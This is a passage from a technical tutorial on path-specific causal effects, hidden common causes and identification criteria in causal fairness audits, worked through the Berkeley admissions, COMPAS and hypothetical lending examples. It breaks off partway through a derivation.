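# Path-specific effects with hidden common causes, and how causal fairness audits depend on the assumed graph

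## What a path-specific effect is and why fairness audits use it

A path-specific effect is the part of one variable's effect on another that travels along chosen causal routes, with the other routes switched off. The idea comes from mediation analysis, the statistical study of how effects come about. For example, *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) considers how much of a job-search workshop's effect on depression comes from the jobs that participants go on to find. Fairness researchers adopted the idea because a protected attribute such as sex or race can affect a decision through several routes, and people judge those routes differently. A lender that refuses women because they are women does something different from a lender that refuses people with low incomes, even if both refuse women more often. To separate the two, an auditor has to work out how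 much of the disparity comes through each route.

### The Berkeley admissions case

The standard example comes from the University of California, Berkeley. In the autumn of 1973, its Graduate Division decided on 12,763 applicants to 101 departments, admitting about 44.2% of the 8,442 men and 34.6% of the 4,321 women (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*). Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell investigated the gap in *Science* in 1975. When they compared men and women within each department, the significant difference disappeared. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into, and the investigators concluded that the admissions committees were not systematically biased against them. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a trend in a whole population disappears or reverses within its subgroups.

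The pattern is easy to see in the six largest departments, which had more than a third of the applicants. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998) give the numbers used in the table below in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* and note that the gap looks worse in these departments than on the campus as a whole.

| Department | Share of the 2,691 men who applied there | Share of the 1,835 women who applied there | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women |
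|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 6% | 62% | 82% |
| B | 21% | 1% | 63% | 68% |
| C | 12% | 32% | 37% | 34% |
| D | 15% | 20% | 33% | 35% |
| E | 7% | 21% | 28% | 24% |
| F | 14% | 19% | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 100% | 100% | 45% | 30% |

Departments C to F each rejected roughly two-thirds or more of their applicants. More than nine in ten of the women applied to these departments, compared with about half of the men.

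So the bottom row does not show whether anyone discriminated. A gap of that size could arise because committees marked women down everywhere, or because men and women applied to different places, even if the committees never looked at sex. An auditor can tell these situations apart only with an account of what causes what.

### A causal model of the case

Write A for the protected attribute, here the applicant's sex (0 for men, 1 for women). M is the mediator, a variable that A affects and that in turn affects the outcome; here it is the department. Y is the outcome, 1 for admission and 0 for rejection. A structural causal model gives one equation for each variable, with its direct causes and some unrecorded background factors (the U terms) as inputs:

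A = f_A(U_A)

M = f_M(A, U_M)

Y = f_Y(A, M, U_Y)

The functions can have any shape. The causal graph shows the same information in a drawing, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect: A → M, M → Y and A → Y. Two causal paths lead from sex to admission, A → Y and A → M → Y. The arrows an auditor leaves out matter as much as the ones included, because each omission is an assumption. For example, Bhadane and colleagues draw no arrow from admission to department because the admission decision came later.

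An intervention replaces one of the equations with a fixed value. Sending every applicant to department C, whatever they would have chosen, is an intervention on M. The resulting admission rate can differ from the rate among people who chose C themselves. A counterfactual is what would have happened to the same applicant, with the same background factors, if some variable had taken another value. Y(1) is the decision an applicant would have received as a woman, and M(0) is the department the same applicant would have chosen as a man. The university's records show only what happened to each applicant under the actual values of the variables.

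The three equations above treat the background factors as independent of one another, which may be false. For example, skill in a technical subject could steer an applicant towards a department and also help with admission there. If nobody recorded that skill, it is a hidden common cause of M and Y. The convention is to draw a two-headed arrow between the two variables, M ↔ Y, as described in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020). The statistician William Kruskal objected to the original Berkeley analysis because of a possible hidden common cause, in his case state of residence.

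### Direct and indirect effects

The obvious way to isolate the arrow A → Y is to hold the department fixed and compare Y(1, m), the decision on an applicant treated as a woman in department m, with Y(0, m), the decision on the same applicant treated as a man there. This contrast is the controlled direct effect, and there is one for every department. It has no indirect counterpart because, as Pearl (2013) points out in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which first appeared in 2001, holding variables constant cannot disable the direct arrow.

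Pearl's way round this, which James Robins and Sander Greenland had reached in epidemiology in 1992, is to hold the mediator at whatever value it would naturally have taken for each person. That takes a counterfactual inside a counterfactual. Y(1, M(0)) is the decision on an applicant whom the committee treats as a woman, but who applied to the department that he or she would have chosen as a man. Writing E for the average over all applicants, the natural direct and indirect effects are:

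direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)]

indirect effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

The nested term cancels when the two effects are added, leaving E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], the total effect of sex on admission. This holds for functions of any shape. It requires only that Y(0) equals Y(0, M(0)), which is true because having a man apply where he would have applied as a man changes nothing.

If the graph has no hidden common causes, the nested average comes straight from the table. One takes the women's admission rate in each department and weights it by the share of men who applied there:

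E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ_m P(Y = 1 | A = 1, M = m) × P(M = m | A = 0)

The exact counts for the six departments, reprinted in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), give women an admission rate of 51.6% if they had applied to departments in the same proportions as men. The actual rates were 44.5% for men and 30.4% for women. The direct effect of being a woman is +7.1 percentage points, the indirect effect through department is −21.3 points, and the total is −14.2. On these assumptions, the committees favoured women, but the effect of department choice outweighed this.

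The split between direct and indirect effects can depend on whose department choices are used, as it does in the Berkeley data. Starting from the women's choices gives Y(0, M(1)), where the committee treats the applicant as a man but the department is the one the applicant would have chosen as a woman. That average is 30.25%, against the women's actual 30.35%, so the direct effect is now a tenth of a point and the indirect effect is −14.3. Both splits are legitimate and sum to the same total. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, note that they generally differ unless the attribute and the mediator act on the outcome without interacting. At Berkeley the two interact a good deal, since women had an advantage of 20 points in department A and small advantages or disadvantages elsewhere. Department A also drew 31% of the men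 but only 6% of the women.

Which split to use depends on whose treatment is at issue. Pearl describes a hypothetical experiment in which the female applicants keep their departments and change only the sex on the form, which corresponds to the tenth of a point. An auditor who reports "the direct effect" should name the baseline, because the choice of baseline changes the answer by seven points. Even the tenth of a point is an average of gaps that offset one another, since women did better than men in department A and worse in C and E. Bhadane and colleagues make the general point that a direct effect of zero does not mean that each department decided fairly.

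### Effects along chosen paths

Dividing an effect into direct and indirect parts is too coarse when there are two or more mediators. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) imagine an agency that hires construction workers. A is the applicant's sex, M is the number of children the applicant has, W is the score on a test of physical strength, and Y is the hiring decision. Sex affects the other three variables, the number of children affects the test score and the decision, and the test score affects the decision. Nabi and Shpitser think it reasonable, for construction work, that sex should affect the decision through a strength test, but wrong for it to do so directly or through the number of children.

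To define the effect along A → W → Y alone, one lets the arrows on that path carry the changed value of sex, 1, and lets every other arrow carry what it would have carried at the baseline, 0. Then one works forward through the graph:

- The number of children lies off the chosen path, so it stays at M(0).
- The test score responds to the changed sex but to the baseline number of children, which gives W(1, M(0)).
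- The decision responds to that test score, with its other two inputs, sex and children, at baseline.

The result is:

effect along A → W → Y = E[Y(0, M(0), W(1, M(0)))] − E[Y(0)]

Subtracting this from the total effect leaves the contribution of the other three paths: the direct arrow to the decision, the path through children alone, and the path through children and then the test score. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, describe the same operation as blocking arrows in the graph. Leaving only A → Y open gives the natural direct effect, and blocking only A → Y gives the natural indirect effect.

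When all the equations are linear the nested notation becomes unnecessary, because the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, work through a graph of the same shape as the hiring example. Write b(AM) for the coefficient on the arrow from A to M, and so on. The effect along the direct arrow and both paths through children is then

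b(AY) + b(AM) × b(MY) + b(AM) × b(MW) × b(WY)

and the effect through the strength test alone is b(AW) × b(WY). Outside linear models there are no fixed coefficients to multiply, and the general definition has to do the work.

### Identification, and an assumption that no experiment can test

An effect can be defined even when it cannot be computed from the assumed graph and the data. An effect is identified when the graph and the distribution of the data determine its value. If two models share the same graph and imply the same data distribution but give different values for the effect, it is not identified.

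Estimation is a separate problem that comes after identification. Only 25 women applied to Berkeley's department B, so its 68% admission rate for women is an imprecise estimate, which a few more years of records would improve. More records would not fix a failure of identification. Once the graph includes M ↔ Y, Bhadane and colleagues find that some model with no arrow from sex to admission can reproduce the Berkeley data, as can models with the arrow. Even a million more applicants from the same process would not show which model is correct. Whether an effect is identified depends on the graph and the paths chosen, and some path-specific effects are not identified even when there are no hidden common causes.

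Natural effects also need an odder assumption, called cross-world independence because it relates two situations and nobody is ever in both. For a direct effect at Berkeley, it means roughly that how an applicant would fare as a woman in any given department is unrelated to which department that applicant would have chosen as a man. In symbols, Y(1, m) is independent of M(0), if necessary among people with the same recorded background characteristics.

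Suppose applicants can choose between only two departments. As men, half of them would choose the first. As women, half would get into the first if they applied there, and half would get into the second. If choices and prospects are unrelated, the average of Y(1, M(0)) is 50%. If each person's choice as a man is the one department that would admit that person as a woman, the average is 100%. If that choice is instead the one department that would reject that person as a woman, the average is 0%. An experimenter who could assign sex and department at random would see the same three 50% rates in every case. The experimenter would learn the choices from one group of people and the prospects from another, and so couldn't tell how the two are related within one person.

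Observing that would require putting the same people through both conditions. Robins and Greenland described a crossover trial that would do this, provided the first condition had no lingering effect on the second. Such trials are rarely possible even in medicine, and a fairness audit cannot run one for sex, because the same applicant cannot live once as a man and once as a woman.

The assumption of cross-world independence is usually implicit in the equations. It follows automatically if the background factors are independent across equations, as in Pearl's structural model. Robins's more cautious model can have the same graph, but it restricts only what happens within one world at a time, so cross-world independence does not follow. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the graph alone whether the assumption holds.

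It is hard to picture how this assumption could fail, but Andrews and Didelez (2020) give a medical example in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*. They imagine a gene that slows walking in people who have not had knee replacement surgery and worsens scarring in people who have. The gene affects walking speed in one world and quality of life in the other, and never both in the same world. Every condition that an experiment could check would hold, but we still could not identify how much of the surgery's effect goes through walking speed and how much goes by other routes. Andrews and Didelez concede that real examples are hard to find. Still, the fairness methods of Nabi and Shpitser and of Chiappa and Gillam both rely on the assumption, so an audit that uses either method does too.

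### Allowed and forbidden paths

The link to discrimination came from a US appeals court ruling, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996). The court said the central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, sex or other protected group "and everything else had been the same". Pearl read this as a nearly literal description of the natural direct effect, in which race or sex is changed but qualifications keep the values they would have had without the change.

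Others soon counted more than the effect along the direct arrow as discrimination. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) calls that effect direct discrimination. It defines indirect discrimination as the effect along paths through "redlining" attributes, which are variables such as neighbourhood that can stand in for race. Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination more generally as the presence of an effect along "disallowed" paths, which depend on the domain. For example, the path from sex to hiring through a fitness test may be allowed for a job on a building site but not for one at an accountancy firm.

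They tried this on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the risk-assessment tool COMPAS had scored before trial in 2013 and 2014. They allowed race to influence the prediction of reoffending through prior convictions but not directly. In their first model, changing race from Caucasian to African-American along the direct route multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. When they refitted the model to keep this ratio between 0.95 and 1.05, accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.4%. Anyone who believes that convictions reflect unequal policing would also forbid the route through convictions, and 1.3 would then measure only part of the forbidden effect.

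Chiappa and Gillam applied the same idea to individuals instead of averages, and Chiappa published the final version in 2019. Under their definition, path-specific counterfactual fairness, a decision is fair to a person if it matches the one that person would have received had the protected attribute been different along the unfair paths only. They contrasted this with counterfactual fairness, an earlier and stricter definition that Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, which requires the decision to stay the same when the attribute changes along every path. Under counterfactual fairness, any influence of sex on the decision is unfair, so auditors do not have to sort paths into allowed and forbidden ones.

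The two definitions lead to different conclusions about Berkeley admissions. Bhadane and colleagues show that in this setting counterfactual fairness implies equal overall admission rates for men and women, so the gap of nearly ten percentage points violates it. If the path through department is allowed, the gap alone is not a violation, and the audit only has to examine the direct arrow.

Chiappa and Gillam call the effect of sex through department choice "not unfair". This is a moral judgement that cannot be derived from the data. Later work such as *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) says explicitly that such labels depend on ethical standards and context. The 1975 investigators were less comfortable with this route than textbook accounts suggest. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) quotes their remark that women "are shunted by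 their socialisation and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields, and argues that the outcome can still count as unfair for that reason. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) raises the possibility that a department advertised its programme in a way that put women off. In that case, the university would have caused part of the −21 points, but the admission counts would be the same.

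## Choosing the outcome, the paths and the graph

The Berkeley audit had an obvious outcome, the admission decision, but other audits have several possible outcomes. In Broward County, COMPAS gives a defendant a risk score, a judge decides whether to release the defendant, and the police may later arrest the defendant again. An auditor could look for a racial disparity in the scores, the decisions or the arrests. This choice affects what the result means and how easily hidden causes can bias it.

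### Scores, decisions and later events

Hidden common causes matter least when Y is the output of an algorithm. Suppose the scoring formula is fixed and the auditor has every input exactly as the program received it. The equation for the outcome is then Y = f(A, M), with no background factor U_Y. A hidden common cause of M and Y would have to change the score without changing any input, which is impossible. The auditor can measure the direct effect by changing the entry for race, leaving the other inputs alone and running the program again. If race is not an input, the direct effect is zero.

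Hidden causes can still link the inputs to one another or to A. Heavy policing of a neighbourhood could lengthen both a defendant's juvenile and adult records. Where a family settled could be associated with race and also affect the criminal record. In that case, the auditor cannot tell how much of the difference in records is due to race, and so cannot compute the indirect effect even if they know the formula.

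A hidden common cause can again link the mediator and the outcome if the audit file omits one of the program's inputs. Suppose a lender's program uses occupation and bank-account history, but the auditor receives only occupation, which is the mediator. If family wealth affects both inputs, it is a hidden common cause of occupation and the lending decision. If the inputs share no cause except the protected attribute, there is no such link, but the audit will count the path through account history as part of the direct effect.

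This is a practical problem for audits of résumé screeners built on language models, which *PopResume* (2026) evaluates with a causal model. The screener reads the whole document, so an auditor who records only the degree and the years of experience omits the phrasing, the hobbies and much else that could affect the output. Random variation in the model's answers is harmless by comparison, if it is unrelated to the applicant.

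When a person makes the decision, the auditor almost never has all the inputs. In *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) give the example of prison sentences, where the data may cover the offence and criminal history but not housing, family background or birthplace. A judge may hear about a defendant's housing in court, and unstable housing may also have contributed to the criminal record. Auditors of medical decisions have the same problem, because they see only the chart of a patient the doctor saw in person.

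Later events, such as a new arrest or a loan default, have even more unrecorded causes and also depend on people other than the decision-maker. For example, a disparity in arrests partly reflects where the police patrol. Repayment data also come from a selected sample, because a lender sees repayments only from the applicants it accepted.

### The Standard Fairness Model

Drawing a full causal graph means deciding how every pair of variables is related, which is hard when a file has thirty columns. Many audits use a template instead. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) introduced it, and *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) developed it into the Standard Fairness Model. The template adds a fourth group, Z, to the A, M and Y of the Berkeley graph. Z contains the confounders, which may be associated with A but are not affected by it, and which can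 affect M and Y. Both Z and M can contain several variables.

For the COMPAS data, Plečko and Bareinboim put age and gender in Z, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge in M. For the Berkeley data, they leave Z empty. *PopResume* and *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) still use this template.

The template saves work by assuming that no hidden common causes link the groups, apart from the association between A and Z. For mediators, the *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* (2024) requires the recorded confounders to block every non-causal path between the mediators and the outcome. This assumption rules out M ↔ Y. Schröder and colleagues relax the template by allowing hidden common causes between A and each of the other three groups, but they do not include M ↔ Y.

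The auditor also cannot use the data to show that the template is wrong. Zhang and Bareinboim point out that the template fits any distribution of the four groups of variables, because it does not require any of them to be independent. They present this as a sign of generality.

### Direct, indirect and spurious parts

The previous section split the total effect of A. But the gap that people complain about is the raw difference between the groups, E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0], where the bar means "among people with". Part of that gap may come from Z and not be an effect of A at all. Zhang and Bareinboim therefore split it into three parts:

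spurious part = E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0]

indirect part = E[Y(0, M(1)) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 1]

direct part = E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y(0, M(1)) | A = 1]

The spurious part compares the two groups as they would fare if everyone had A = 0, so only differences in background remain. The indirect part then lets the mediators respond to A = 1, and the direct part lets the outcome respond to it as well. As with the total effect, the middle terms cancel and the parts add up to the raw gap. (Zhang and Bareinboim define the direct effect in the opposite direction and subtract it, which comes to the same thing.)

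Under the Standard Fairness Model, ordinary records are enough to compute all three:

spurious part = Σ P(Y = 1 | A = 0, m, z) × P(m | A = 0, z) × [P(z | A = 1) − P(z | A = 0)]

indirect part = Σ P(Y = 1 | A = 0, m, z) × [P(m | A = 1, z) − P(m | A = 0, z)] × P(z | A = 1)

direct part = Σ [P(Y = 1 | A = 1, m, z) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0, m, z)] × P(m | A = 1, z) × P(z | A = 1)

Each sum runs over all values of m and z.

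Take an invented lender. A is 0 for applicants from an ethnic majority and 1 for those from a minority, Z is the area where they live, and M is their occupation, reduced to salaried or self-employed. The lender approves majority applicants at these rates:

| Area | Salaried | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| North | 90% | 70% |
| South | 80% | 40% |

Approval rates are five percentage points lower for minority applicants in every cell. In both areas, half of the majority applicants are salaried, compared with a quarter of the minority applicants. Sixty percent of majority applicants live in the north, compared with 40% of minority applicants.

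The lender approves 72% of majority applicants overall. If they were spread across the two areas as minority applicants are, the rate would be 68%, so the spurious part is −4 points. If, in addition, only a quarter of them were salaried, the rate would be 60%, so the indirect part is −8 points. The lender approves 55% of minority applicants, which leaves a direct part of −5 points. The total gap is −17 points.

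The results depend on the choice of baseline, as in the Berkeley example. Zhang and Bareinboim give a second version of the formula that starts from the majority group and changes the direct route first. Here it gives −5 for the direct part, −7 for the indirect part and −5 for the spurious part.

How the auditor sorts the variables matters more. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a confounder. But Zhang and Bareinboim treat location as a mediator in an example about religion and hiring, because believers choose to live near places of worship. If the lender's auditor decides that ethnicity affects where people live, area moves from Z to M. The spurious part then disappears and the indirect part grows from −8 to −12, even though the data haven't changed.

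Researchers also disagree about whether the spurious part is discrimination. In Zhang and Bareinboim's example, a company hires only people with more education, and education makes people less religious. Believers therefore get fewer jobs, although religion has no effect on hiring. In a simulation of 5,000 applicants, the whole gap appeared in the spurious part, while the natural direct and indirect effects were close to zero. Zhang and Bareinboim call this "spurious discrimination" and accept that the company might justify it. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, say that a correlation due to a confounder should not count as discrimination.

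Confounding can also hide an effect. Makhlouf and colleagues imagine a system that fires the same share of teachers, 5.8%, whether their pupils started the year with high or low scores. Schools in rich areas have more high-scoring classes, and the system is especially likely to fire teachers there who get a low-scoring class. It would fire 13% of teachers if all of them had low-scoring classes, compared with 4.4% if all had high-scoring ones.

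### What grouping the mediators hides

The Standard Fairness Model leaves the arrows inside each group unspecified, so a hidden common cause of two mediators causes no problem as long as both are in the same group. For example, the auditor doesn't need to know whether juvenile offences affect later charges or something else affects both.

A grouped indirect effect combines all the indirect paths into a single number, so effects along different paths can cancel out. Binkyte and colleagues describe a hiring process in which political belief affects both home address and community service, and both affect the decision. They think an employer could defend using community service but not address. Suppose conservative candidates lose six points through address and gain six through community service. The grouped indirect effect would be zero, and an auditor who checked only that number would miss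 the effect through address.

To separate the two, the auditor has to draw the arrows between the mediators after all. Hidden causes inside the group can then also create a recanting district, which makes some path-specific effects impossible to compute. Grouping is therefore most useful when the auditor would give every mediator in the group the same moral label.

### Which paths to forbid

In the lending example, the indirect part runs through occupation. The lender can argue that self-employed people have less predictable incomes and default more often. US law on disparate impact, which covers neutral-looking practices that harm a protected group, allows a defence of this kind, called business necessity. *Mind the Gap* (2024) describes this as a question of which variables a decision-maker may justifiably use.

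A critic can accept everything the lender says about default and still object to penalizing self-employment. Perhaps minority applicants are self-employed because employers refused to hire them. A lender that rates them lower for being self-employed then adds a second penalty, and even if the lender is right about the risk, that does not settle whether it should be allowed to do this.

Both sides can agree on the graph and on every number and still disagree about whether to allow the path through occupation. The forbidden effect is 5 points if that path is allowed and 13 if it is forbidden. More loan records would make these estimates more precise but would not help anyone choose between them. Evidence about employers could support or weaken the critic's premise, but someone would still have to decide whether a lender is responsible for what employers did.

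Rules for labelling paths can also conflict. Binkyte and colleagues suggest that a path with several mediators in a row is acceptable if at least one of them is defensible. In the construction example, Nabi and Shpitser forbid the path that runs through children and then the strength test, but this rule would allow it. An auditor can avoid imposing one answer by reporting the paths separately where possible and stating who chose the labels and why.

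### Can race or sex be a cause?

All these formulas set A to 0 or 1 and leave the rest of the model in place. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that this is a mistake for categories such as sex and race. Causal models assume modularity, meaning that one mechanism can change without altering the others. In the Berkeley graph, this implies that women's choice of departments could change while sex and the committees' response to it stayed the same.

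Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that being a woman is a social status, and that patterns such as who studies mathematics are part of that status. They compare it to Catholicism, where belief in papal infallibility is part of what makes the religion what it is, rather than an effect of being Catholic. If the belief disappeared, the religion would be different, and we would have no reason to expect it to have the same effects.

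They use earlobes to show why this matters for discrimination. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is being irrational and perhaps unkind, but we wouldn't usually class this with sexism. Rejecting women is different because of how society treats women in many other settings. A causal graph draws those other patterns as separate effects of sex, so calculating the direct effect excludes them and, on this view, removes what made the act discriminatory. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, had already argued that "discrimination" both describes and evaluates an act, so a counterfactual comparison cannot detect it on its own. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) says more cautiously that such comparisons may need an incoherent theory of what race is.

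Even if we accept sex as a cause, a statistical difficulty remains. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, show that models with independent background factors and no causes of A treat the attribute as if it were randomly assigned. For law school applicants, this implies that the men who applied would, had they been born female, look just like the women who applied. But in the 1950s, most of those men would probably not have gone to college if born female. Fawkes and colleagues find random assignment plausible for birth sex in a whole population, but much less so for race. The Standard Fairness Model assumes this only among people with the same Z, but Z contains only recorded variables.

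One reply is to redefine A, the cause, as the decision-maker's perception of race, which James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011. This fits an experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers similar résumés under stereotypically white or Black names and counted the callbacks. Changing the names let them vary perceived race without changing anyone's race.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, partly agrees but points out a limit that matters for path-specific audits. An employer's perception today cannot explain why an applicant has fewer qualifications, because the applicant acquired them years ago. Perceived race can therefore replace race on the direct path but not on the path through qualifications. Weinberger prefers to say that the experimenter manipulates a signal of race, and that the name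 matters because employers use it to infer the applicant's social category. This is compatible with race being a social construct.

The method works best when the signals are few and easy to isolate, as on a paper résumé or in the input to an algorithm. It works badly in person, where every gesture is a possible signal and it is unclear what to hold fixed. Weinberger describes a restaging of the first Clinton–Trump debate of 2016 in which actors of the opposite sex copied the candidates' words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male "Clinton" more than they had the original, partly because he smiled so much. But people read a smile differently in a man and a woman, so perhaps the actor should have smiled less.

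Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, make this point even about decisions made from a file. They discuss a finding that prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees at similar rates when their recorded charges and prior arrests matched, which the researchers took as evidence that perceived race had little effect. But a prosecutor who knows that Black people face a higher risk of arrest may find a clean record more impressive in a Black arrestee than in a white one, so the same entries can mean different things depending on the arrestee's race.

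The two sides are fairly close. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not say that empirical tests of discrimination are impossible, and Weinberger agrees that setting aside the path through qualifications is a normative assumption. Weinberger's strongest point is that the law needs some causal test, because without one it could not distinguish an employer who rejects people for their race from one who simply dislikes a candidate. The objection is also weaker against some effects than others. Changing a name or a race field and rerunning a program is a definite operation with a definite result. The indirect effect of race through occupation requires us to imagine a different working life, and it is much less clear what that life would contain. In either case, an auditor who compares people with equal records is assuming that equal records call for equal treatment, and should state that assumption in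 the audit.

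## Deciding whether the effect can be computed from the data

After drawing a graph and labelling its paths, an auditor checks whether the effect along the forbidden paths is identified. The answer depends only on the graph and the labels, so the auditor can work it out on paper before opening the data. Statistical software will usually return a number even when the effect is not identified, with nothing in the output to indicate the problem.

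### When every common cause is recorded

A path-specific effect can be out of reach even when the graph has no hidden common causes. Avin and colleagues explain why with an example about AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients. In their simplified graph, AZT can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. Everything except the headaches affects survival directly, so there are four paths:

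- AZT → survival
- AZT → pneumonia → survival
- AZT → pneumonia → antibiotics → survival
- AZT → headaches → painkillers → survival

Suppose researchers suspect that AZT and painkillers interact badly. They want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the painkillers they would have taken without it, which means switching off the path through painkillers. This effect is identified. Headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so the researchers can hold the headaches at their level without AZT and get the same result. The survival rate is then

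Σ_h P(survival | AZT, h) × P(h | no AZT)

where h runs over the possible values of headache. The researchers do not even need to know who took painkillers.

The same question about antibiotics has no such answer. The calculation would have to use each patient's pneumonia status with AZT where pneumonia affects survival directly, and their status without AZT where it leads to antibiotics. The result depends on how often each combination of the two occurs in the same patient. Suppose one third of patients would get pneumonia without AZT and two thirds with it. The drug might cause pneumonia in one third of patients and make no difference to the others. Or it might reverse every patient's outcome, protecting the third who would have fallen ill without it and making everyone else ill. Avin and colleagues use proportions like these to prove that even experiments on every variable in the graph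 would not determine the effect.

A variable like pneumonia is called a recanting witness because it would have to respond to one value of A on one path and a different value on another. A path leads from A to the witness, and both a chosen path and an unchosen path lead from the witness to Y. This pattern is called the "kite" because of its shape. In a graph without hidden common causes, a path-specific effect is identified if and only if it has no recanting witness.

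A quick check follows from Steen and Vansteelandt's statement of the criterion. The auditor lists every path from A to Y and groups the paths by their first arrow. If the paths within each group all have the same label, there is no recanting witness. The AZT example fails this check because two paths begin with the arrow to pneumonia, and the researchers want to keep one and switch off the other.

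Whether the effect can be computed depends on which paths the auditor labels unfair, as well as on the graph. In the construction example, Nabi and Shpitser forbid both paths that begin with the arrow from sex to children, so the forbidden effect is identified. Binkyte and colleagues' rule requires only one defensible mediator per path, so it allows the path through children and then the strength test but still forbids the path from children straight to the decision. This makes the number of children a recanting witness, and the forbidden effect is no longer identified. An auditor who uses Nabi and Shpitser's labels can therefore compute the effect they consider unfair, but one who applies Binkyte and colleagues' rule to the same graph and data cannot.

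When the check succeeds, the formula follows from the graph. It has one term for each variable, conditional on that variable's direct causes. The auditor sets A to 1 in a term if the arrow from A to that variable begins a chosen path, and to 0 if it begins an unchosen one. With M for children and W for the strength test, the average needed for the path A → W → Y is

E[Y(0, M(0), W(1, M(0)))] = Σ E[Y | A = 0, m, w] × P(w | A = 1, m) × P(m | A = 0)

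where the sum runs over all values of m and w. Only the term for the test has A = 1.

Avin and colleagues note that a linear model can identify an effect despite a kite, because each path has its own product of coefficients. An auditor who fits linear regressions will therefore get a separate figure for every path, however the paths are labelled. If there is a recanting witness, the graph alone does not justify these figures, which also depend on the assumption that the equations are linear.

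### Adding hidden causes

When the graph has hidden common causes, a recanting witness still means that a path-specific effect can't be computed from the data, but the absence of one no longer guarantees that it can. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (Shpitser, 2012) extends the criterion from single variables to districts.

Two variables are in the same district if a chain of two-headed arrows connects them. A variable with no two-headed arrows is a district of its own. If one hidden cause affects three variables, the auditor draws a two-headed arrow between each pair, so all three are in one district.

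Variables that share a hidden cause cannot have separate terms in the formula, so each district has one joint term, which can use only one value of A. If the effect requires A = 1 for one member of the district and A = 0 for another, the auditor would have to know how the first variable's value under A = 1 relates to the second's value under A = 0, which no records contain. Shpitser calls such a district a recanting district. A recanting witness is the case where a single variable causes the conflict.

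The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Draw the graph, with a two-headed arrow between any two variables that share a hidden cause. Label every path from A to Y as chosen or unchosen.
2. Erase A and its arrows. Also erase any variable that now has no directed path to Y.
3. Sort the remaining variables into districts.
4. Look up where each path from A entered these districts. If a chosen path and an unchosen path enter the same district, the effect is not identified.
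5. Check that the total effect of A on Y is identified.
6. Write out the formula for the total effect. Set A to 1 in the terms for districts that chosen paths enter, and to 0 in the terms for districts that unchosen paths enter. Then subtract E[Y(0)].

Step 2 can split a district. Suppose one hidden cause affects both department and a scholarship, another affects both the scholarship and admission, and the scholarship affects neither department nor admission. Once the auditor erases the scholarship, department and admission are in separate districts.

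The fifth step is easy if no two-headed arrow touches A, because the total effect is then always identified. Otherwise, A shared a district with at least one other variable, and erasing A may have split that district into pieces. Steen and Vansteelandt explain that records always determine the term for a complete district but may not determine the term for a piece of one. To check whether they do, the auditor needs an algorithm that Jin Tian and Judea Pearl developed for total effects, which several software packages include.

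Shpitser proved that an effect is identified if it passes both steps 4 and 5, and that an effect failing either step is not identified unless the auditor adds assumptions that the graph does not contain. The proof relies on the cross-world independence assumption in Pearl's structural model, and Shpitser warns that none of the identification results hold without this or a similar assumption.

### One mediator, with and without a hidden cause

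Suppose the auditor wants the direct effect in the Berkeley graph with no hidden causes. Erasing sex leaves two districts, one containing only department and the other only admission. The chosen path enters the admission district and the unchosen path enters the department district, so the two don't conflict. The total-effect formula uses the sum Σ_m P(Y = 1 | A = a, m) × P(m | A = a). Setting A to 1 in the admission term and to 0 in the department term gives the same sum and 51.6% admission rate as before.

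If technical skill is a hidden common cause of department and admission, the graph also contains M ↔ Y. Department and admission are then in one district, and A has an arrow into each of them, so neither the direct nor the indirect effect is identified. The total effect is still identified because nothing hidden affects sex. The auditor can therefore report the 14.2-point gap across the six departments but cannot say how much of it comes from the committees.

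The algebra shows where the calculation fails. Write U for the hidden cause, with values u. The nested average is

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ P(Y = 1 | A = 1, m, u) × P(m | A = 0, u) × P(u)

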